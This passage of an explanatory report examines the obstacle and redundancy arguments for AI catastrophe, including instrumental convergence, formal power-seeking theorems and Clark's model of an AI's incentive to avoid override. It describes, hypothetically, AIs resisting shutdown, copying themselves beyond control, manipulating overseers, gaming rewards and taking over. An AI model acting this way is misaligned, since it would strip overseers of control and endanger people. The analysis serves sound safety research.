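# Why advanced AI might harm or marginalise humanity: the obstacle and redundancy arguments

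## The two arguments and the terms they share

The obstacle argument and the redundancy argument each explain how highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) could be disastrous for people without hating them. According to the obstacle argument, an AI would harm humans because they threaten its goals or hold resources it could use. According to the redundancy argument, people would suffer because AI does what employers, governments and others have needed people to do. Philosophers and AI researchers developed the obstacle argument, mostly since 2007. The redundancy argument is older and comes from economics. The two arguments rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not affect the other.

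The AI systems of late 2026 write and debug software, work on hard problems in mathematics and science, and carry out computer tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, often with little supervision. They still depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. The strongest forms of both arguments concern later systems that would no longer need people for these things.

### The obstacle argument

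1. An AI has lasting goals, and it could achieve them more fully if humans were dead or no longer in control.
2. Humans threaten those goals, or they hold resources that would serve them.
3. The AI is able to remove humans, either by killing them or by ending their power to interfere.
4. Nothing else that the AI values outweighs what it would gain.
5. Therefore the AI has sufficient reason to remove humans, and will do so if it acts on its reasons.

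The second premise combines two motives, and an AI could have one without the other. If people can no longer switch it off, they pose no threat to it, but it may still have a use for the land they live on.

The argument took its present form over about five years. In *The Basic AI Drives*, written for a 2008 AI conference, Omohundro (2007) argued that a system with a harmless goal could still be harmful, because advanced AIs of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources unless their designers took explicit steps to prevent it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the argument's best-known line in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagined an AI that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and wrote that such an AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms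 which it can use for something else".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which considers an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The AI might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation gave it the most decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying the human species, it would turn on its makers without any change in its goal. A footnote gives both motives: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later added a more specific threat in *Instrumental Convergence*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that people who have built one superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, can build another that might take a share of everything the first one wanted, which gives the first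 a deadline it does not control.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, describes three ways AI could gain enough power to remove humans. An AI might be far more capable than people at tasks that bring power, such as weapons research or persuasion. This is the only route that requires superintelligence. AIs no cleverer than people might instead gain power by cooperating in very large numbers, since software is easy to copy. Or people might hand power over, as when an army lets software control its drones.

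The premise about lasting goals assumes more than it seems to. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that "goal-directed" can describe very different machines. A utility maximiser, which always takes whatever action scores highest on one fixed measure of outcomes, has a reason to control anything that could affect the score. But a system can push towards an outcome in many circumstances without seizing every opportunity to bring it about. Grace imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts but never considers manipulating everybody's brains, because its designers did not give it that kind of behaviour. She grants that economic pressure favours some goal-directedness, since customers want to give a machine an objective and have it work out the rest. It is an open empirical question whether that pressure extends to the dangerous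 kind, and customers have a reason to avoid maximisers if they are hard to use safely.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note in *AI Survival Stories* that humanity might survive an AI that is indifferent to people rather than benevolent. An AI absorbed in obscure mathematics, or one that left for space, would have no reason to harm anyone. But they add that if a company's system left, the company would build one that stayed. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody, and says OpenAI would call that a failure and build a new one. This is a good reply to anyone who expects development to stop at an indifferent AI, but it does not show that the replacement would be dangerous.

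### Goals, intelligence and misalignment

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to its final goals. For the pi calculator, calculating decimals is a final goal and acquiring computers is an instrumental one. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Bostrom claims this for a wide range of goals and situations, but not for all of them.

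Its companion is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It implies that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would not necessarily be wise enough to see that it should not. The thesis relies on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. We may call this man irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

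On this definition, the thesis holds even if there are objective moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, because a superb planner might lack the ability to grasp them. Yudkowsky's own formulation, which Caplan (2016) quotes, is stronger because it includes the claim that "moral internalism", roughly the view that moral judgements motivate by themselves, is false. Caplan, an economist, found most of the wording too full of jargon to judge, but he agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", which is enough for the obstacle argument.

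Bostrom acknowledges that a very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers will find easy to build.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for planning ability but deny that planning ability alone could threaten humanity. They argue that a really dangerous AI would need a broader intelligence that includes reflection on its own goals, and that such reflection would push it towards ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting in this way. Their answer seems right, but a different worry, which they credit to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is more serious. Human intentions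 and training data will constrain an AI's goals, so those goals won't be a random draw from all possible goals. Grace makes the same point by noting that image generators learn what human faces look like and almost never leave out the nose. A system that learns human values from many examples might also come close, though nobody knows how close it would need to come. The orthogonality thesis therefore removes a guarantee of safety without showing that danger is likely.

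For that, the argument needs a reason to expect misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Bales and colleagues describe two ways in which reinforcement learning can produce it. Developers using this method score a system's attempts at a task, rather than specifying how to do it, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. First, the score can reward the wrong behaviour. Developers meant one system to win a boat-racing game but rewarded it for in-game points, so it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Second, even with a suitable score, a system can learn behaviour that doesn't suit new situations. Another system learned to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and to pick up shields for protection. It kept collecting shields in a world without monsters.

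These small failures in games show how misalignment can arise, but not how large it could become. The definition also measures an AI only against its developers' intentions, so a misaligned system may be harmless, like the shield collector, and a perfectly aligned one may harm third parties. For example, Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to want AI workers devoted to the company's success, and companies are often in conflict with one another.

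### The redundancy argument

1. AI does more cheaply what people used to do for employers, states or anyone else with power over resources.
2. Those who held the resources provided for people, or shared power with them, because they needed them.
3. Nothing else secures people's income and influence, whether property, law, votes or goodwill.
4. Therefore people lose some or all of what they had.

The classic statement is Wassily Leontief's comparison of workers with horses. Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, had made the comparison since the 1960s, and his *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) drew on the replacement of horses by tractors. The fullest version is his chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He wrote that computers would do to mental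 work what engines had done to physical work, and that the human role in production would shrink as the horse's had. The number of horses in the United States had fallen by 85 per cent by 1960, according to the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.

Leontief went on to write, in a less often remembered passage, that things would have gone very differently for horses if they had been able to vote and join a political party, and that Congress could have put twenty million unemployed horses out to pasture. For people, he proposed shorter hours and income transfers from outside the market. So he accepted the premises about cheaper machines and dependence on work, but thought politics could make the remaining premise false.

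His forecast has not come true so far. According to the same essay on horses, American unemployment has generally stayed far below its 1982 peak, and median real wages have not fallen. This counts against his timing, but it does not show what would happen if machines could do nearly everything, because they have not yet been able to. Horses, too, remained in use as canals and railways spread, and declined only when the combustion engine replaced them in almost every role.

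The argument covers two different situations. In one, a misaligned AI holds the power, has no use for people, and lacks the concern for them that would otherwise protect them. Yudkowsky illustrates this case in his essay on sunlight with the example of horses, which could end up at the glue factory because their work did not always pay for their hay.

In the other situation, no AI is misaligned. Every system does what its owner asks, but markets and states no longer depend on people, so they stop serving them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could gradually lose influence in this way through ordinary incentives, without any overtly hostile AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic needs. *Why do we need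 social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, contrasts them with the older picture, in which AI systems suddenly seize control. Making every AI faithful to its owner would remove the danger from a misaligned AI, but it might do nothing for a person who owns no AI and whose work nobody buys.

### How bad the outcomes could be

The mildest outcome is marginalisation, a decline in people's share of income, influence or resources that stops short of total disempowerment. Disempowerment is the loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether or not people survive. It may happen slowly or through a takeover, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans. Gaining that power through trade does not count as a takeover if the AIs keep to the terms. The more severe outcomes are a collapse of the human population and extinction.

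Authors define catastrophe differently, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. Cappelen and colleagues say humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, nearly goes extinct, or loses its autonomy, meaning that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count a loss of political control alone, in which AIs govern but people lead fairly free private lives, although this is disempowerment by the definition above. They also describe an intermediate case, in which AIs take the Earth and leave humanity something like a wildlife refuge.

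### An accounting rule

To see how the arguments fit together, it helps to write down what an AI would gain and lose. The following rule is this report's own device and not a result from the literature. An agent able to remove humans gains by it only if

**threat removed + resources freed > cost of removal + human usefulness + value of living humans**

where the last term is the value that the agent, or those it trades with, place on living humans. The agent's own final goals supply the unit, so for the pi calculator every term is a number of decimals.

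The obstacle argument concerns the left-hand side. "Threat removed" is the expected damage that people would otherwise do by shutting the AI down, altering it or building a rival. "Resources freed" is what Yudkowsky calls the opportunity cost of leaving you alive, in the passage that Caplan answers. The cost of removal includes the risk that the attempt fails. The premise that the AI is able to remove humans implies that it can bear this cost, and the premise that nothing outweighs the gain implies that the right-hand side as a whole is smaller than the left.

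Where it concerns a misaligned AI, the redundancy argument is about human usefulness. While an AI needs people to run power stations and make chips, killing them would deprive it of that work. Once machines do all of it, human usefulness drops to nearly zero. Uselessness alone gives the AI no reason to remove people, so this form of the argument leads to removal only if people also threaten the AI or occupy something it values.

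The rule uses "only if" because removal may pass the test and still not be the AI's best choice. Disarming people might eliminate most of the threat with less effort, while preserving whatever use or value they have. The terms also change together. As an AI grows stronger, people threaten it less and are easier to remove. In the wildlife-refuge case, Cappelen and colleagues note, humans pose no threat, and their only drawback for the AI is the resources they use. Their fate then depends on whether the AI wants those resources more than it, or anyone it deals with, wants living people.

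The rule applies only if an agent adds up the terms and acts on the total. Grace's Walmart system might never make that calculation. There may also be no such agent when markets and states stop serving people even though no AI is misaligned. Each employer compares a wage with the price of a machine, each government looks at where its revenue comes from, and people can be displaced without anyone deciding that they should be.

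## Whether most goals give an AI reason to seek power

The obstacle argument begins with an AI that would gain from removing humans, but its defenders rarely claim to know what the AI's goals will be. They rely instead on instrumental convergence. In 2012 Bostrom defined a convergent goal as one that would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue. His list includes survival, resources, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking and better technology. Later writers often treat all of these as forms of power, since an agent that is dead or has no resources can do little to influence events.

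### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

There is a gap between something being useful and an agent going after it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Goal Realization: power would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
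3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Even fewer people want to rule the world, and the expectation of failure is only part of the reason. J. Dmitri Gallow, in the draft *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire. The money might help Gallow, but he won't try to get it because he would rather keep the time that would take, and he would probably fail anyway.

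Defenders of instrumental convergence accept this point. The Arbital article on instrumental convergence, from an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that a $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. To show that a strategy is convergent, you have to show that no alternative serves most goals better. The article argues that "don't acquire resources" is unlikely to be the better strategy for most goals.

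Some people told Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few downsides. He replied that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this is a claim about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open. His reply seems only half right, because greater ability lowers the risk of failure and shortens the attempt, whatever the agent wants. But it doesn't make acquiring resources any less undesirable for an agent that minds what it would have to do to people.

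The distinction matters most in the argument of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, first published in 2021. He holds that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
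5. This problem will grow to the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the premises about alignment and power-seeking. If power helps with most goals, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives an AI no reason to seek power. But as Thorstad points out, the step to full disempowerment requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and a mere preference for more resources over fewer is not enough to support that step.

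### Counting options

Suppose an AI can either shut down or carry on, and carrying on lets it choose any one of three outcomes. We know nothing about how it ranks the four possibilities, so we treat every ranking as equally likely. Shutdown comes first in six of the 24 rankings, or a quarter of them. In the rest, the AI has reason to carry on even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because the outcome it most prefers is one of the three it can reach only by carrying on.

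Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much it values later rewards, so an agent with γ close to 1 cares nearly as much about the distant future as about the present. They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and define the power of a state s as

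**Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]**

R(s) is the reward for being in s. V\* is the total discounted reward that the best policy would collect from s onwards. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probability. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because power should reflect only what the agent can do next. The fraction stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

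In the example above, suppose each outcome lasts for ever once the AI reaches it, and each outcome's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The formula then reduces to the average of the best available reward, which is 1/2 for shutdown and 3/4 for the choice among three outcomes.

Turner and colleagues prove two results. The first is that if one state offers every future that another does, or a relabelled copy of those futures, then the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if you shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the first state as favour the other. The second is that if two actions lead to separate regions, and one region contains a copy of the other, then heading for the larger region is at least as likely to be optimal, again for most shuffles. Shutdown does badly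 when states are compared by their options, because it is a state that leads only to itself.

From here they conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad objects that the obstacle argument needs this conjecture but the theorems don't establish it, a problem he calls premise shifting. The shutdown result helps answer the objection that we could simply switch off an AI that was trying to disempower us, but it gives no reason to think an AI would try. And in the sense of power that the theorems use, an AI that seeks the best position from which to save the whales is also seeking power.

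The objection is sound, but the shutdown result still matters. People who can switch an AI off threaten its goals, so an AI with reason to avoid shutdown has some reason to weaken their control. It might do this by running a copy of itself elsewhere, which is far less than disempowering everyone. Whether it would do better to attack first depends on how strong it is and what bargains it could make.

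*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves an earlier theorem that deals directly with resources. It divides the universe into regions and lets an agent use resources from one region in another. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in the region where humans live, and can extract resources there without a lasting loss, as a solar panel eventually produces as much energy as it took to make. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, then every optimal strategy includes extracting some. An agent that cares slightly about the human region still extracts resources if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the state of the human region could matter to it.

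The theorem guarantees only that some extraction takes place. To show how far extraction can go, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use an example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a string of ones and zeros, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a digit to get energy and use the energy to change another digit. If the regions it cares about contain enough zeros to change, it burns every digit, or all but one, in any region to which it is indifferent. They acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on, so the model may be a poor guide to which strategies a limited system would find.

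Thorstad's best objection to Turner and colleagues is that their result depends on how outcomes are counted. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep. The AI can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything available outside, so the result about actions implies that most shuffles favour going in. In the example with four outcomes, splitting shutdown into five kinds of sleep gives eight outcomes, so a random ranking puts some kind of sleep first five times in eight.

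You could reply that no intelligent AI would care much about the difference between one sheep and the next. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but it gives up the method. If an AI may value many states in much the same way, we can no longer predict which side it will choose by counting the states on each side. Dreamland shows that what "most goals" favour can depend on how finely someone divides up the outcomes, not that AIs would happily go to sleep.

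### What can be said without knowing the goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim in a more general framework. He models an agent that moves through a decision tree, where some branches are its own choices and others are decided by chance, until it reaches a final outcome. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each possible outcome. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

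Tarsney then defines a random agent, which maximises expected utility (the average value of a plan's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and whose utilities are drawn at random. The draw treats all outcomes alike, leaves every pattern of utilities possible, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. It represents our ignorance about an AI's goals, and he doesn't claim that real AIs get their goals this way.

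There are several ways to say that one position offers a wider range of lotteries than another, and they support different degrees of convergence:

| Sense of power | Position A gives more power than position B if | How often a random agent chooses A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | all of B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's range, so A extends it in every direction | Almost always |
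| Permuted inclusion | A would include B's lotteries, and more, if we relabelled the outcomes | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | B's lotteries would lie strictly inside A's range if we relabelled the outcomes | More than half the time |

Under inclusion, an agent loses nothing by choosing A, because every lottery in B is also in A, and for some goals one of the extra lotteries is better than anything in B. Under interiority, the agent almost always gains, because whichever of B's lotteries it likes best, A also contains a version with a little probability moved from a worse outcome to a better one.

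Relabelling weakens the result because an extra option may attract only agents who would have chosen that branch anyway. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down offers more in the permuted sense. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, so the chance of going down is even with or without the additional lottery.

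Inclusion gives some support to the older claims about survival. An AI that survives can usually do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened after its destruction, and it has other options too. This argument does not depend on counting outcomes, so Dreamland does not undermine it in the same way. Free information also never reduces what an agent can bring about, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power come closer to interiority, although Tarsney admits that supposing they help with every possible end requires a good deal of idealisation.

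Real choices rarely fit these relations, since most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can both cover every case and predict what random agents will tend to choose. An example with ten possible outcomes shows why. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and has an equal chance of each of the other nine. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one can guarantee itself a good result in the first position but has only an 11/12 chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/9 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/4 chance in the second. Which position gives more power therefore depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please, and we can't tell that without knowing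 about its goals.

The problem is smaller when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an expected utility maximiser, absolute power is at least as good as any other option, whatever the agent wants. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because slightly changing the available lotteries only slightly changes their value. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more informative about an AI that could plausibly control everything than about one living among many rivals, where bids for power are risky and even the winners end up constrained.

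Even then, the AI has to compare what it could get by taking control with what it already has. Suppose it expects to get 90 per cent of everything it could want by cooperating with people, and that a bid for control would get it everything or nothing. It should try only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If cooperation would bring it just 1 per cent, a 2 per cent chance is enough.

Tarsney also leaves open how far one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. He describes friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. Each friend has absolute power in his sense. Conflict starts when agents want different things and won't defer, as the obstacle argument assumes.

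### Whether the AI cares how it gets there

Gallow's results look much worse for instrumental convergence than Tarsney's. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. He finds that, given any two plans, she is equally likely to prefer either one. He does find that she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires in many simple cases, and to make choices that give her more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking.

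He warns against reading much into a bias. People asked to choose a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to choose it. More choices also don't always mean more safety. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers her the same choice again if she survives. All else being equal, the bias towards later choices makes her more likely to play Russian roulette.

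Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they let the agent care about different things. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, and different routes can lead to the same one. Gallow lets his agent, Sia, care about the routes as well. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, she might prefer not to take time away from that to turn humanity into computers. Once the route is part of the outcome, no two actions lead to exactly the same outcome, so no action can offer everything another does. The simple argument that an agent loses nothing by surviving then fails.

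Tarsney considers a similar case where an AI is averse to seeking power. He agrees that this would rule out near-certain predictions of power-seeking. But he suggests that if we know nothing about the AI's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it, so the tendency to seek power might remain. An AI built to finish tasks will presumably care more about results than about how it achieves them, which favours Tarsney's model. An AI with firm rules about how it may act is closer to Gallow's model.

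A commenter on Gallow's draft found a different weakness in it. A random agent may well be equally likely to prefer a plan made of a million small changes to the world or a plan that first improves the AI's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Yet nearly all of the best plans, whatever the goal, could still start with better technology. The commenter is right that we can learn little about a first step that many plans share by knowing that any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred. Gallow replied that two of his biases would have opposite effects in such a case. More plans begin with the improvement, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be larger. The commenter then suggested removing both effects by making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same, and still expected the improvement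 to be worthwhile.

None of this depends on Sia being safe. Gallow also proves that in a choice among three acts, a random Sia has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing any given one, which is worrying if one of the acts is to exterminate humanity.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the dispute about random goals by treating humans' ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, whatever its goal. The direction of the incentive then follows from assumptions about the AI's persistence and doesn't require a probability distribution over goals. But the paper concedes that knowing the incentive's direction without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

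### More resources than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means to say that resources help an AI achieve its goals. On one common view, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Sharadin considers several baselines and concludes that we should always compare the action with a specific alternative.

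He uses the example of a man called Brett to show the danger of leaving out the alternative. Brett will achieve almost any goal better by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This should worry you only if you expect Brett to face that choice, however terrible it sounds.

Sharadin then applies the same test to resources. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than none would help with almost any goal. This is harmless, he argues, because an AI will seldom have only those two options, and we could make sure of that by giving every agent a basic income. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than moderate amounts would be dangerous, but it would not help with many goals. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now, a million dollars is no more use to him than one dollar.

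This is a good objection to the claim that nearly every conceivable goal leads to unlimited acquisition, but a weaker one to claims about the goals defenders usually have in mind. The Arbital article imagines a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. Even with a goal this modest, the AI could always build a stronger fortress around the button or store more energy for repairs. The gum example differs because the purchase happens now and there is soon nothing left to improve. Sharadin's basic income would satisfy an AI only if a moderate amount of resources were enough and it trusted people to keep paying.

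### Goals that come from training

Agents with random goals are useful for representing our ignorance of an AI's goals, but developers do not choose goals at random. Thorstad makes this point in his remaining objection to Turner and colleagues. An agent's values might make shutdown its best option, even if most ways of shuffling those values among the outcomes would make it avoid shutdown. The agent would still choose shutdown, because it acts on the values it has.

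Thorstad argues that an agent with decent values need not have been lucky to get them. He gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If he swapped the values he gives to the two outcomes, he would rob her, and if blackmail and murder were also options, most ways of shuffling his values would favour some crime. But adding crimes to the list does not make him more likely to commit one, because he got his values from his upbringing rather than from a random shuffle. He thinks an AI with a reasonable, though imperfect, capacity for moral learning could acquire decent values just as reliably.

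The Arbital article partly agrees. If you love a particular oak tree, you won't cut it down for wood, even if doing so would serve most of the other goals you might have had. The article presents convergence as a fact about the range of possible agents and explicitly not as a forecast. It concludes that engineers who want an AI that does not acquire resources will have to build one on purpose.

The article also counts goals differently from the mathematical results. It counts only goals that a fairly short computer program could express, and sets a rough threshold at 90 per cent of them. Most of the desires in Gallow's sample would be far too irregular to qualify, so the two approaches could easily give different answers about what "most goals" favour. The 90 per cent figure is an intuitive judgement rather than a derived result.

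Training does not draw goals at random, which gives reason for both reassurance and concern. It is reassuring that language models show considerable moral understanding, as Thorstad notes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is decent evidence that such systems need not take a badly worded instruction literally. It is weaker evidence of what they would do with a real opportunity to take power, and Thorstad acknowledges that an AI planning to disempower humanity would not help itself by telling us.

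One reason for worry is that developers have commercial reasons to train systems that finish long tasks and find ways around obstacles. Many goals drawn at random would be ones for which money and computing power are useless. Training for productive work should leave fewer of those and more that need resources, access and time. Thorstad's own examples of failed training include an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut down whole forests in new surroundings. Like the earlier failures in games, this one is small, but it shows that training can produce an agent that seeks more of a resource than its developer wanted.

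*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a paper on models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers, treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis and holds that the recent criticisms change what researchers need to demonstrate. That view seems right. Researchers can use mathematics to identify the goals for which the benefits of power outweigh its drawbacks, but they still have to investigate whether training produces those goals.

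### The goals that would make the argument work

Goals that give an AI reason to seek power have to be open-ended, so that more resources continue to help. They also have to concern the long run, because acquiring power takes time that the AI could have spent on its task. Suppose an AI makes one component a day, and could double its output by first spending ten days acquiring machinery. An order for 15 components would take 15 days without the machinery and 17.5 days with it. For an order of 100, the machinery would cut the time from 100 days to 60. If the AI's goal is to make as many components as possible, it will make more by acquiring the machinery first over any period longer than 20 days.

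A limited goal helps make an AI safer, but how the AI pursues the goal also matters. An AI that wants to be as certain as possible that it has completed its 15 components might keep acquiring resources to check and guard them. Designers could instead ask for a plan that is merely good enough, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that building a second, powerful AI to pursue the goal might also count as good enough.

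Finally, for an AI to have reason to disempower people, its concern for them must not outweigh what it stands to gain. Misalignment alone does not guarantee this, since a misaligned AI may be as harmless as the game-playing system that kept collecting shields. Thorstad suggests that to be dangerous in this way, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh disempowering us. A level of concern that restrains a weak AI might not restrain one that could take control of everything, because the more powerful AI has more to gain.

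An AI's concern for humans also has to be of the right kind to protect them. In the Bit Universe, an agent that cares about the human region still does not leave it alone. The agent values ones there, so it turns as many digits as it can into ones and burns nearly all the rest.

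## When an AI would attack humans as a threat and when it would bargain

An AI whose goals conflict with people's goals does not have to fight them. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc notes that nation-states also have conflicting goals but rarely try to destroy one another, and argues that anyone who predicts destruction must explain how a conflict of goals would lead to it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the general point, but reply that fear of retaliation helps to keep states at peace and that humanity may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that AIs might face very hostile conditions, in which people keep replacing them and taking what they produce. Whether an AI fights therefore depends on what people can do to it and what it could gain from a deal.

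### Two ways people could threaten an AI

People can stop an AI from achieving its present goals by switching it off or retraining it to want something else. Under present law, the company that owns the system decides whether to do so. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains why even a partly aligned AI would have something to fear. If its goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, the company will want to replace it with a system whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, because that system would be worth much more to the company.

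An AI could escape this threat by running copies of itself on machines that people do not control. Soares and Yudkowsky describe a threat that would be harder to escape, which is that people could build a rival superintelligence. Even if the first AI won every confrontation, it would still face this danger for as long as people had the knowledge, chips and electricity to try again. Unlike people, the rival might also match the first AI in ability.

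One reply is that a dominant AI could guard against rivals with very little effort. Training a powerful AI takes specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. An AI that had already defeated humanity's armies could take over the chip factories and monitor the power stations, and killing everybody would then add little to its safety. This is a good reply to the claim that the threat of rivals alone would lead a dominant AI to exterminate people. It is weaker while the AI is only one power among several and cannot inspect every data centre, or if people learn to train AIs on much less hardware. Guarding against rivals would still take some resources, so an AI that placed no value on people might still prefer to be rid of them. But by removing the threat, it would gain at most the resources it would have used for guarding, plus safety from any danger the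 guarding would have missed.

### What an override costs an AI

In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Clark sets out the cost of human override in general terms. Let X\* be how much of its goal an AI expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, v the probability that people do intervene, and L the average loss to the goal if they do. The AI then expects to achieve

**X\* − vL**

Suppose an AI faces a one in ten chance of an override that would make it lose half its goal. The expected loss is 5 per cent of the goal, so the AI has no reason to sacrifice more than that to prevent the override.

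Clark acknowledges that this result is nearly true by definition once its conditions are stated. The AI must have a goal that takes time to achieve, regard that goal as settled, and expect that people won't correct any of its mistakes. An AI that was unsure of its goal, or that relied on overseers to catch its errors, could be worse off if it escaped those overseers.

Even an AI that meets the conditions can comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge or remove them. The best response depends on the drawbacks of each, so the incentive Clark identifies is not enough to predict what the AI will do, as he admits. An AI that behaves well gives people little reason to intervene, so v is already low and the AI would gain little from a more aggressive response.

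Clark's more original argument is that even an AI whose goal is human welfare could manipulate the few engineers and officials able to overrule it. Killing everyone would defeat its purpose, but if it simply adds up everybody's welfare, harm to a handful of overseers barely changes the total. Clark accepts that the argument fails if the AI counts loss of control as a harm to everyone it governs, or treats manipulation as something it must never do. His paper therefore gives good reason to expect some pressure against oversight, but little reason to expect it to take the form of an attack.

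### Why both sides usually prefer a settlement

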